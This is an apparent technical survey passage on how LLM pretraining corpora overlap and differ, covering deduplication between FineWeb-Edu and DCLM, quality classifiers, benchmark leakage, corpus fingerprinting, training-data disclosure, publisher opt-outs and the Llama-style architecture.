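In *Zyda-2*, Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024) merged four corpora for the company Zyphra: a less strictly filtered version of FineWeb-Edu (the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated educational), DCLM, Zyphra's earlier Zyda-1, and Dolma's web text. They used MinHash to find duplicate pages, including those with small differences. When a page was in more than one corpus, they kept the copy from the corpus they ranked highest. Deduplication removed 13% of documents and about 11% of tokens.

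| Corpus | Higher-ranked corpora | Tokens before | Tokens after | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | 3.85 trillion | 3.35 trillion | 13% |
| Zyda-1 | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM | 1.06 trillion | 0.94 trillion | 11% |
| Dolma (web) | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, Zyda-1 | 1.21 trillion | 0.97 trillion | 20% |

The DCLM row is the most informative. DCLM draws on every Common Crawl archive before 2023, and FineWeb on 96 archives that cover much of the same period, yet only 13% of DCLM's text had a close match in the educational part of FineWeb. The overlap can be this small because the filtering is heavy. Li and colleagues, who built DCLM, kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%, so two teams can select quite different text from the same archives.

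The true overlap in pages is probably higher than 13%, because Tokpanov and colleagues set a strict threshold. They used eight groups of 16 hash functions, which would match two pages with a similarity of 0.75 only about 8% of the time, compared with 77% for FineWeb's settings. This comparison is rough because they split pages into 25-character pieces, while FineWeb uses five-word pieces. FineWeb and DCLM also extract text with different programs, which could easily push two copies of one page below the threshold. The 13% also excludes the rest of FineWeb, which is much larger than its educational part.

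Tokpanov and colleagues examined DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and found that about 80% of the documents in each corpus were duplicates of others in the same corpus. They did not report whether the pages the two corpora share are also the ones each repeats most. If so, counting each distinct page once understates the shared pages' influence on training.

Neither comparison covers Nemotron-CC, FineWeb2 or Olmo 3's corpus, and neither measures shared sites or gives the share of URLs that FineWeb and DCLM have in common. The best evidence on shared sites is the core of about 40% of domains that Paris and colleagues found in the unfiltered crawl. Any single site is unlikely to matter much in a broad corpus, though, since even the most common site in C4 supplied less than 0.05% of the corpus's pages.

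Elazar and colleagues compared how often the 1,000 most common words appear in each corpus. C4, mC4-en, OSCAR, OpenWebText, The Pile and RedPajama were quite similar, while collections of code, academic papers and image captions differed greatly from them. This is a crude test, because words like "the" and "and" reflect a text's style more than its content. But it shows that corpora with few identical documents can still have much the same mixture of language.

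Datasets that share pages can still differ in the kind of text they contain. Every page in FineWeb-Edu is also in FineWeb. But Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia articles and academic papers, while those trained on FineWeb were better at predicting ordinary web pages and forum posts.

The relevant sense of sharing depends on the type of failure. Two models are unlikely to reproduce the same obscure paragraph unless both were trained on the same page or a copy of it. But they can learn a popular misconception from entirely different pages, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to how many misconceptions they will share.

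## The classifiers that choose which pages are kept

Fixed rules remove spam and broken pages, but they leave trillions of tokens of dull or badly written text. Many recent pipelines therefore add a quality classifier, a small model that scores every page so that developers can keep only the high-scoring ones. In DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, this step discards about 90% of the text. Two teams that start with the same crawl can end up with very different corpora, or with nearly the same one if they use the same classifier.

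### How a classifier scores a page

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard method. The developers collect a small set of documents that they consider good and an equal number of random web pages, then train the classifier to tell the two apart. An ideal classifier would give page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

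where p_good(x) is the probability of x among the good documents and p_web(x) its probability on the ordinary web. A page that is three times as likely among the good documents scores 0.75. The developers rank all their pages by score and keep a fixed fraction from the top.

Because the score depends on a ratio, a page can score well by being unlike the ordinary web, even if it isn't much like the good documents. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of the pages. The models generally got better at ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but with most choices of good documents, they eventually got worse at predicting those documents. The researchers conclude that the method works largely by removing bad text.

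For years, developers usually relied on Wikipedia to supply or point to their examples of good documents. Meta's classifier for the first Llama model learned to recognize web pages that Wikipedia cites as references, and Google used Wikipedia and books for PaLM. The CCNet pipeline compares pages to Wikipedia without using any examples of bad text. A small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts each page token by token, and the pipeline calculates the page's perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty (−log p) per token. A perplexity of 30 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Pages with low perplexity read like Wikipedia. The pipeline sorts pages from low to high perplexity into a head, a middle and a tail, and users can drop the tail.

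### DCLM's classifier

When Li and colleagues built DCLM, they compared Wikipedia with other sets of good documents. Their classifier uses fastText, a fast, simple program that here looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half good and half random pages from their own version of RefinedWeb.

The best set of good documents combined OpenHermes 2.5, a machine-written collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, with highly rated posts from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes the combined set as mostly conversations with GPT-4.

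The table gives the scores of models with 7 billion weights on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Good documents | Share of pages kept | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2 (similar to GPT-3's) | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
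| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 |

Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of pages. They found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training data, so they relied on benchmark scores.

### FineWeb-Edu's classifier

Penedo and colleagues started from ratings instead of a set of good documents. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from one Common Crawl archive for educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5. They prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because it might otherwise favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

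Rating all of FineWeb this way would have taken a great deal of computation, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller model to predict Llama's ratings. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression predicts the rating from those numbers. Even this classifier needed 6,000 processor-hours to score FineWeb. They kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A test model trained on the result scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb.

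On 50,000 pages that it had not seen in training, the classifier got an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 82%. But the score measures how well the classifier matches Llama's ratings, so if Llama underrates some kind of useful page, a classifier that also underrates it will score higher than one that doesn't.

### Nemotron-CC's combination

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, argue that filters this strict leave too little text for the longest training runs. Their team at Nvidia combined three classifiers. Two were trained like FineWeb-Edu's, on the same 460,000 pages, but with ratings from Mixtral 8x22B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B instead of Llama. The third is DCLM's classifier, unchanged.

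Each classifier divides the pages into 20 groups of about 5% each, numbered from 0 (worst) to 19 (best). A page's final score is the highest of its three numbers, so a page that the classifiers place in groups 6, 11 and 19 gets 19. Su and colleagues then continued training a partly trained model on text from each group, and used its results on nine tasks to merge the 20 groups into five quality levels. The top level has 12.6% of the tokens and the second has 11.5%. Nemotron-CC includes all five levels with labels, so users can choose their own cut-off.

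In a test on 13 archives, the combined classifiers rated 25% of the text as high quality, while each classifier alone rated between 9% and 14% as high quality. Models trained on the larger selection did about as well as those trained on the smaller ones.

### Where the same classifiers turn up again

Like Nemotron-CC, *GneissWeb* (2025) uses DCLM's classifier, alongside one of its own. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tests a classifier trained on the same two sources of good documents as DCLM's. The Allen Institute used DCLM's filtered text to train Olmo 2.

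*IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small model, applies both filters in turn. The model's web text comes from DCLM-Edu, the part of DCLM that also scores well on FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The minimum score was 2.75 in the first stage of training and 3.2 in the second. The same classifier selected the machine-written textbooks in the training data.

Other projects reuse the filtered text or the method for building the classifier. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists FineWeb-Edu among the sources for a multilingual model. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) tried FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which was trained only on English pages, and then trained a Portuguese one by the same method. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a classifier for educational content in Arabic.

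### A common classifier and a common crawl

Suppose two teams start from the same crawl and each keeps 10% of the pages. If their classifiers are unrelated, the teams will have 1% of the crawl in common (10% × 10%), which is a tenth of each corpus. If they use the same classifier and cut-off, their corpora will be identical. If they use the same classifier on crawls with no pages in common, their corpora will share no pages but will still contain the same kind of page.

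FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers agree only weakly on which pages to keep. Su and colleagues ran both on a single Common Crawl archive. FineWeb-Edu's picked 5.2 million pages and DCLM's picked 7.3 million, but only 1.2 million pages were picked by both. That is 22% of FineWeb-Edu's picks. In the test on 13 archives, DCLM's classifier rated 11% of all text as high quality, so 22% is only about twice what chance would produce. The 13% overlap between the finished corpora is a less reliable measure of how much the classifiers agree, because differences in text extraction could hide matching pages.

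The two classifiers overlap more in the subjects they favour. *Organize the Web* breaks down each classifier's selections by topic and format. Both classifiers increase the share of pages about politics, health, science and history, and of tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. DCLM's classifier keeps more pages about entertainment and games, and more comment sections and creative writing.

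To measure how much this mix matters, *Organize the Web* trained models on random pages drawn in each classifier's proportions of topics and formats. The random pages gave 84% of the average improvement from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but only 35% of the improvement from DCLM's. Much of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. Another team could arrive at a similar mix with few of the same pages.

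One Llama model's ratings affect every corpus filtered with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. If that model gave low ratings to accurate pages written in a plain or old-fashioned style, all of those corpora would lose such pages, even from sites that were never in FineWeb. Every model trained on those corpora would then learn less about the subjects those pages cover.

The choice of classifier matters less when the cut-off is milder. If two teams each keep 60% of the same crawl, 60% of each corpus will also be in the other even if their classifiers are unrelated. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped only the lowest-scoring 40% of pages within each topic, which also prevented the classifier from removing whole topics. But they repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times, so the scores still have a large influence on what the model learns.

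### Test questions near the top of the ranking

Exam questions are short, clear and educational, and they often come with answers. A filter that selects for those qualities may also keep leaked copies of the benchmarks that developers use to test their models. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French-English models. They hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 ordinary FineWeb documents and had four classifiers rank all 100,000.

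DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make any leaked copies of the questions about 20 times as common in the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. The Gaperon team's classifier did not favour them much. It was trained on ratings from another Llama model, but the prompt for those ratings asked about accuracy, clarity and general usefulness instead of educational value. The wording of the prompt can evidently matter as much as the choice of rating model.

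Godey and colleagues also searched for MMLU's questions in the training data of two generations of Olmo. They found exact matches for 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's, which includes DCLM text. Some of the matches are not evidence that the data contains MMLU, because a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" could appear in unrelated text.

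It is less clear whether the leaks raise scores. All ten models that Godey and colleagues tested scored about 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the matched questions, but most were not trained on Olmo 2's data. Their corpora may have included the same pages, or the matched questions may be easier. When Li and colleagues removed the overlaps with MMLU that they could detect in DCLM and trained a new model, its score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

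A filter can contribute to correlated failures because it increases the share of text that has the favored form, whether or not the text is accurate. DCLM's classifier uses only words and word pairs, so it cannot check whether an answer is true. It could rank a confident, well-organized explanation of a common myth as high as a correct explanation.

Developers also have a reason to keep using such filters. The Gaperon models scored below others of similar size on benchmarks, although a language model judge tended to prefer text generated by the versions trained mainly on the filtered web pages. Godey and colleagues list other possible causes of the low scores, including details of their training code. Still, a team that chooses its filter by benchmark score will probably choose one like DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's.

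### Telling the corpora apart

Different pipelines leave detectable differences. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a transformer with 160 million weights to identify which corpus a text came from. They trained it on 160 million tokens from each corpus and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each. It correctly classified 74.8% of texts from C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, compared with 33.3% expected from random guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb, its accuracy was about 88%. Two machine-learning researchers who looked at examples and then sorted 100 texts averaged 63%.

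These three corpora were filtered by rules and deduplication, without a quality classifier of the kinds described above, so small differences in the early steps are enough to make them recognizable. C4's punctuation rule is probably one clue, because it removes headings and lists that other corpora keep.

To find out what else the program was using, Mansour and Heckel changed the texts and trained it again.

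| Change to the C4 and FineWeb texts | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o mini rewrites each sentence and keeps the format | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o mini rewrites the text more freely | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o mini rewrites the text and avoids unnecessary formatting | 66.0% |
| A program strips out line breaks, list markers and extra spaces | 72.4% |
| A simpler classifier sees only how often each word occurs | 63.5% |

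Removing the layout lowered accuracy a lot, but rewording the text with the layout intact made little difference. The word counts show small differences in vocabulary too. When Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o mini sort samples into 13 subject categories, C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb had similar proportions of each. The corpora with stronger filtering had much less advertising, and FineWeb-Edu had more science and education.

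Two of their other comparisons help separate layout from content. DCLM uses RefinedWeb's rules, yet the program told the two apart 99% of the time. DCLM's extraction software often puts blank lines between sentences, which makes its text easy to recognize whatever the topic. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb and went through the same extraction, but the program still told them apart 78% of the time. That difference must come from which pages the classifier selected.

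### What the differences do to a model

Mansour and Heckel also trained small models on one corpus each, and another on an equal mixture of all seven corpora in their study. The table gives the perplexity of some of these models on new text (lower is better), with a column for each model and a row for each kind of text.

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | RefinedWeb | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
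| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 37.4 |
| DCLM | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 33.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 26.4 |

Every model is best on its own corpus, but the gaps vary. On FineWeb text, the RefinedWeb model is only 2% worse than the FineWeb model, even though the program could tell these two corpora apart 75% of the time. The largest gaps are on DCLM text. They may come partly from the blank lines, which a model would predict poorly if it had rarely seen text laid out that way.

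The model in the mixture column was trained on text that was only one-seventh DCLM, but it predicts DCLM text almost as well as the model trained on DCLM alone. This suggests that these differences are easy to learn. A developer who combines several corpora would therefore lose much of what distinguishes a model trained on one.

A program can also identify a model's pretraining corpus from the text the model writes. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, each pretrained on a single corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu), and had each one generate text from a single starting token. A program trained only on the three corpora identified the right one for 89.15% of the outputs, almost the same as its 89.76% on the corpora themselves. Since it had not been trained on any of the models' output, the models must have picked up features of their corpora. In a similar test with just RefinedWeb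 and DCLM, accuracy fell from 97.4% for the base models to 89.1% for versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

So two models trained on differently filtered corpora do differ. But a program needs only one reliable clue to tell two corpora apart, and that clue may have nothing to do with what a model learns about the world. Suppose one model were trained on an encyclopedia and another on the same encyclopedia with a blank line after every sentence. A program could tell which version a passage came from nearly every time, but the two models would still learn the same facts and the same mistakes. Mansour and Heckel measured how well models predict text and how recognizable their writing is, but not whether they get the same questions wrong.

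I expect the choice of classifier to matter more for shared failures than most of these fingerprints, because it determines which subjects and explanations a model learns from. Two developers who use FineWeb-Edu's classifier may produce corpora that a program can easily tell apart but that leave out the same kinds of page. Using a different classifier changes the content, as the 78% for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu suggests.

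### An unusually similar pair of chatbots

Finished chatbots were mostly easy to tell apart too. Mansour and Heckel collected answers from seven of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to prompts from OpenHermes, the collection that also supplied many of DCLM's good documents. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were hard to distinguish. The small program got 48.7% of their answers wrong, about the same as guessing, and a much stronger one got 30% wrong. The pair was much easier to separate with prompts from two other collections.

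Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek may have fine-tuned its model on GPT-4o's answers to the OpenHermes prompts. To test whether this could produce such a similarity, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. The stronger program's accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o then fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This makes the explanation plausible but is only indirect evidence about what DeepSeek did.

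## Which models use which data

DeepSeek had not published its training data, so Mansour and Heckel had to guess at it. A few developers publish theirs, and their lists show how often separately trained models use the same corpora.

### Open models with published data

Ettinger and colleagues give the full contents of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, and four other developers describe theirs in considerable detail. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a small model, *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss multilingual model, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest model in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family. Marin, an open project at Stanford, published a retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model.

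| Model | Training tokens | Main web sources | Share from Common Crawl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | The team's own selection from 104 archives | 79% |
| SmolLM3 | 11.2 trillion | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, FineWeb2 | 85% of the first 8 trillion |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-HQ, FineWeb2, DCLM-Edu | about 95% |
| Marin 32B | 6.4 trillion | Nemotron-CC | about 92% |
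| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | Nvidia's own filtered and rewritten web pages | at least 46% |

Some of these percentages are estimates. The Olmo 3 figure includes FineMath, a collection of math pages from Common Crawl. The Apertus figure is based on the assumption that training drew on each dataset in proportion to its size. The Marin figure covers only Nemotron-CC, which supplied 97% of the data in the main run and 68% in the final stage. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. Those two percentages exclude some material from Common Crawl that Nvidia lists separately, such as Nemotron-CC-Code.

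The shares for Marin and Nemotron also include pages that a language model rewrote. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia had one of Alibaba's Qwen models rephrase pages from 110 Common Crawl archives, which added 2.1 trillion tokens.

No two of these models have the same corpus, but a few collections appear in several of them. SmolLM3 and Apertus both use FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb2 and DCLM, although Apertus uses only the DCLM-Edu part. The Olmo team filtered its own pages but copied some of the extracted text from the pool DCLM was drawn from. Marin got nearly all its web text from Nvidia. Olmo 3, Apertus and Marin all use FineMath. Every model in the table except Nemotron uses code from The Stack, a collection of GitHub files, or from datasets derived from it.

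Reusing data can also spread a mistake. Near the end of training, the Marin team added a bundle of mathematical text from Dolmino, a collection that the Allen Institute had assembled for Olmo. The bundle included test questions from GSM8K, which Marin's software failed to remove. The team noticed only because the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K. It had learned the questions in Dolmino's format, and the standard test used a different one. With prompts in Dolmino's format, the score was much more reasonable, so a developer who tested only that way could easily have missed the problem. The team returned to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the final stage without the bundle.

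### Models with little published data

The five models in the table are probably not typical. A developer that relies on public corpora can easily disclose its sources, while one that uses a private crawl or licensed text may have commercial or legal reasons not to.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 models against 24 yes-or-no criteria for disclosing pretraining. The 14 models with public data and code met between 14 and 18 criteria. The 27 with only public weights met between one and ten, with an average of 5.2. Most of these 27 gave the size of their corpus, but only one met the criterion for naming public datasets, and none met the criterion for reporting the mix of subjects.

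Developers have often disclosed less about the later models in a family. Meta named the sources of the first Llama model's training data and gave the proportion of each, but its later reports gave only broad categories. DeepSeek's first three models each met six criteria, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash met three. Qwen 3 met five. Its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, six times as many as Olmo 3, but outsiders know far less about the sources of its data. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 gives a total of 15.5 trillion tokens in four broad categories (web text, code, mathematics and knowledge). A developer whose model scores low may still have used the public corpora, since its documents don't settle the matter.

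Developers disclosed more about the training data of older models. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% used some filtered version of Common Crawl. One of them was OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training mix was 60% Common Crawl.

The closed laboratories describe the kinds of data they use but don't name the datasets or give their sizes. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and text it generated itself. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 lists public information, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 is just as general. OpenAI and Anthropic have both donated money to Common Crawl, which suggests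 that they value it but is weak evidence that any particular model was trained on it.

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must list the websites from which they took the most data. The template also has a place for large public datasets. In its summary for SmolLM3, Hugging Face listed DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb2 and others, and stated that it had used no private or licensed data.

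If every developer did the same, outsiders could see which public datasets any two models share, but the published summaries have revealed little so far. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, set out a method for grading the summaries. The results are on AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*, which covers 80 summaries and lists 46 models for which the researchers found no summary. They report that the information is often vague, incomplete or hard to find.

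### Testing which books a model knows

When a developer doesn't name its data, outsiders can test for a particular dataset by checking whether the model knows things it would be unlikely to learn elsewhere. Jia and Nagaraj (2025) did this for Books3, the collection of about 196,000 pirated books that The Pile and RedPajama both included, in *Cloze Encounters*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper.

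Jia and Nagaraj removed a name from a short passage and asked the model to fill it in, without telling it the book's title. In one passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, an unnamed character pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the right answer is "Grover". People score 0% on similar tests. Jia and Nagaraj used about 100 passages from each of 12,916 books, roughly half of which were in Books3.

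The books in Books3 could be more famous than the others, and therefore easier to learn about from reviews and summaries, so simply comparing the two halves would be misleading. Jia and Nagaraj used publication year to avoid this problem. Books3 has unusually many books from 2011 to 2018 and very few from later years, apparently because of when pirates were most active. A book's year therefore helps predict whether it is in the collection, even though nobody chose the books for being easy to learn.

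Suppose Books3 contains 70% of the books from one year and 20% of those from another, and a model is one percentage point more accurate on books from the first year. If publication year affects accuracy only through Books3, then a 50-point difference in inclusion produced a one-point gain, so including a book raises the model's accuracy on it by two points. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, with publication year as the instrument. Jia and Nagaraj applied it to all the years at once.

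| Model | Average accuracy | Gain if the book is in Books3 | Gain relative to average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 (larger version) | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 points | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 points | no detectable gain |

(The paper gives the larger Llama 405 billion weights in its methods and 70 billion in its results.)

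The evidence is strong for the two GPT models, whose gains are more than five times their standard errors, but weaker for Claude and Gemini, whose gains are only about twice theirs. The small Llama showed no sign of having books in its corpus, even though its training data was probably similar to the larger version's, so a negative result on this test doesn't rule out that a model was trained on books.

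The gains were larger for obscure books, as expected if the model also learns a famous book's contents from other pages. Jia and Nagaraj find it puzzling that the estimated effect was negative for the most popular books.

I doubt the instrument more than the test. Books from 2021 onward are nearly absent from Books3, but they also had less time to get into any other corpus before the models' training data ended, and part of the measured gain may come from that shorter time. The estimates also can't separate the effect of Books3 from that of another collection with a similar spread of years, such as one taken from the same pirate library. This second problem isn't serious for the question of shared failures, because two models that learned from the same books share that text whichever file it came from.

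### Dating what a model knows

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that how up to date a model is gives clues to the corpus it was trained on. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on all of them. They call the month with the lowest perplexity, where the model fits the text best, the model's effective cutoff.

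Cheng and colleagues found that three families of models trained on The Pile (Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J) all had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia articles as they stood around March 2020, the date of The Pile's copy of Wikipedia. Models trained on RedPajama matched 2019 versions of the articles, even though RedPajama includes a Wikipedia copy from 2023. This happened because RedPajama's web pages contain many older copies of the same articles, which deduplication missed because their wording differed slightly. C4, which comes from an April 2019 archive, also shifted the cutoffs of several models toward that date. A Falcon model trained only on RefinedWeb had an effective cutoff around January 2020. RefinedWeb excludes Wikipedia's own site but includes other websites that copied its articles.

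A shared effective cutoff suggests that two models have similar training data but does not prove it, because different corpora can produce the same cutoff. If the corpora of separately trained models contain many of the same old copies of documents, the models may all give the same outdated answer about who runs a company or how many people live in a city, and users will not be able to tell from the official cutoff dates.

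### What makes corpora differ

Some developers collect text that Common Crawl lacks. The Olmo team used its own crawler to gather 238 million PDFs of academic papers, which after filtering supplied 13.6% of Olmo 3's corpus. The Allen Institute releases its data, so other developers can use this text too.

Licensed text stays private for longer. Jia and Nagaraj list several reported deals: Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and two academic publishers sold access to their archives, Wiley for about $23 million and Taylor & Francis for about $10 million. Reddit has also made a deal with OpenAI. Deals like these probably do more to separate the large companies' training data from everyone else's than from one another's.

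Training on more languages changes a corpus substantially, but it can also increase the overlap with other models' training data. In the first stage of Apertus's training, about 40% of the available tokens came from FineWeb2, which covers 1,811 languages. For the 20 languages with the most text, the team kept only the better pages. The other languages had too little text to be selective, so the team added no quality filter of its own. Another developer that wants to cover those languages is likely to use the same pages for the same reason. Two models could therefore share more of their training text in a language with little available text than in English.

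The biggest differences come from collections that barely use the web crawl. For *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gathered about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under an open licence. It includes court and company documents, scientific papers, code, and old books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. They compared it with the 1,000 most common domains in FineWeb and found an overlap of less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names. The comparison leaves out FineWeb's many smaller sites, but the low overlap is believable because much of Common Corpus comes from PDFs and library scans. For a scientific paper, a web crawler might collect only the page with the abstract.

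The Common Pile is a similar collection in English. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes it as eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. It partly overlaps with the other corpora, since it includes openly licensed web pages from Common Crawl, and both Apertus and Marin use some of its code.

Models trained on these collections work reasonably well for their size. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, trained two models with 7 billion weights, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. These models performed about as well as the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which had similar training budgets. Langlais and colleagues trained two smaller models on Common Corpus and found them comparable to other multilingual models of their size.

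So it is possible to train a useful model on mostly different text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and two trillion tokens is far less than the 15 to 36 trillion used to train many recent models, so for now training on mostly different text produces a weaker model.

### Publishers' objections to Common Crawl

On April 29, 2026, the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, sent Common Crawl a letter demanding that it stop enabling AI companies to use publishers' work without permission (PPC Land, 2026). Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out of the crawl and wanted their existing pages removed.

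In June a second trade group, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the group accused Common Crawl of infringing copyright on a large scale and possibly of misleading publishers about removals. Common Crawl had agreed to remove New York Times articles, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that some were still available. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, denied lying to publishers and said removal is slow because of how the archive works. Common Crawl keeps a public list of sites that have opted out, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 of them.

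Opting out now has a limited effect on data already collected, because developers have copies of C4, FineWeb and other corpora made from the old archives, and removing a page from Common Crawl doesn't remove it from those copies. The Apertus team therefore looked up which sites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted their pages from its own data back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

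Whether opt-outs make corpora more alike depends on which developers respect them. Suppose two developers have 30% of their pages in common and both delete the same news sites. If those sites were equally common among the shared and unshared pages, the overlap stays at 30%, but both models lack the same news reports. If one developer deletes the sites and the other ignores the opt-outs or pays for a licence, the corpora become less alike.

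I expect open models that respect opt-outs to share more gaps, especially in recent news, while companies that can afford licences fill those gaps in their own models. Comparing two open models' answers about a recent event would then be a poor way to find an error, because both may lack the best reporting on it.

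## The standard architecture and the common tokenizers

Developers who train on different text will probably still use much the same kind of network. Most open models use the Llama-style architecture or something close to it. This is the version of the transformer that Meta's Llama models made standard. Many also use a tokenizer that another developer made. If the architecture or the tokenizer causes a mistake, changing the training text may not remove it.

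### One layer of a Llama-style model

The model first looks up each token in a table, which gives a list of numbers called a vector. Each layer then updates every token's vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes the order of the parts, which in symbols is

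h = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))

y = h + FeedForward(RMSNorm(h))

Here x is the vector that enters the layer and y is the vector that leaves it. Because each step adds to the vector instead of replacing it, information from early layers can reach later ones unchanged.

RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its numbers have a typical size of about 1:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

RMS(x) is the square root of the average of the squared entries of x, γ is a list of learned scales, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If every entry of γ is 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that without normalization the numbers tend to grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer.

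Attention consists of many heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies a token's vector by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of the token at position t with the key of every token s up to that point, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values:

weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_u exp(q_t · k_u / √d)

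output(t) = Σ_s weight(t, s) v_s

where d is the length of the query. In "the keeper lit the lamp because she", a head working on "she" might give most of its weight to "keeper".

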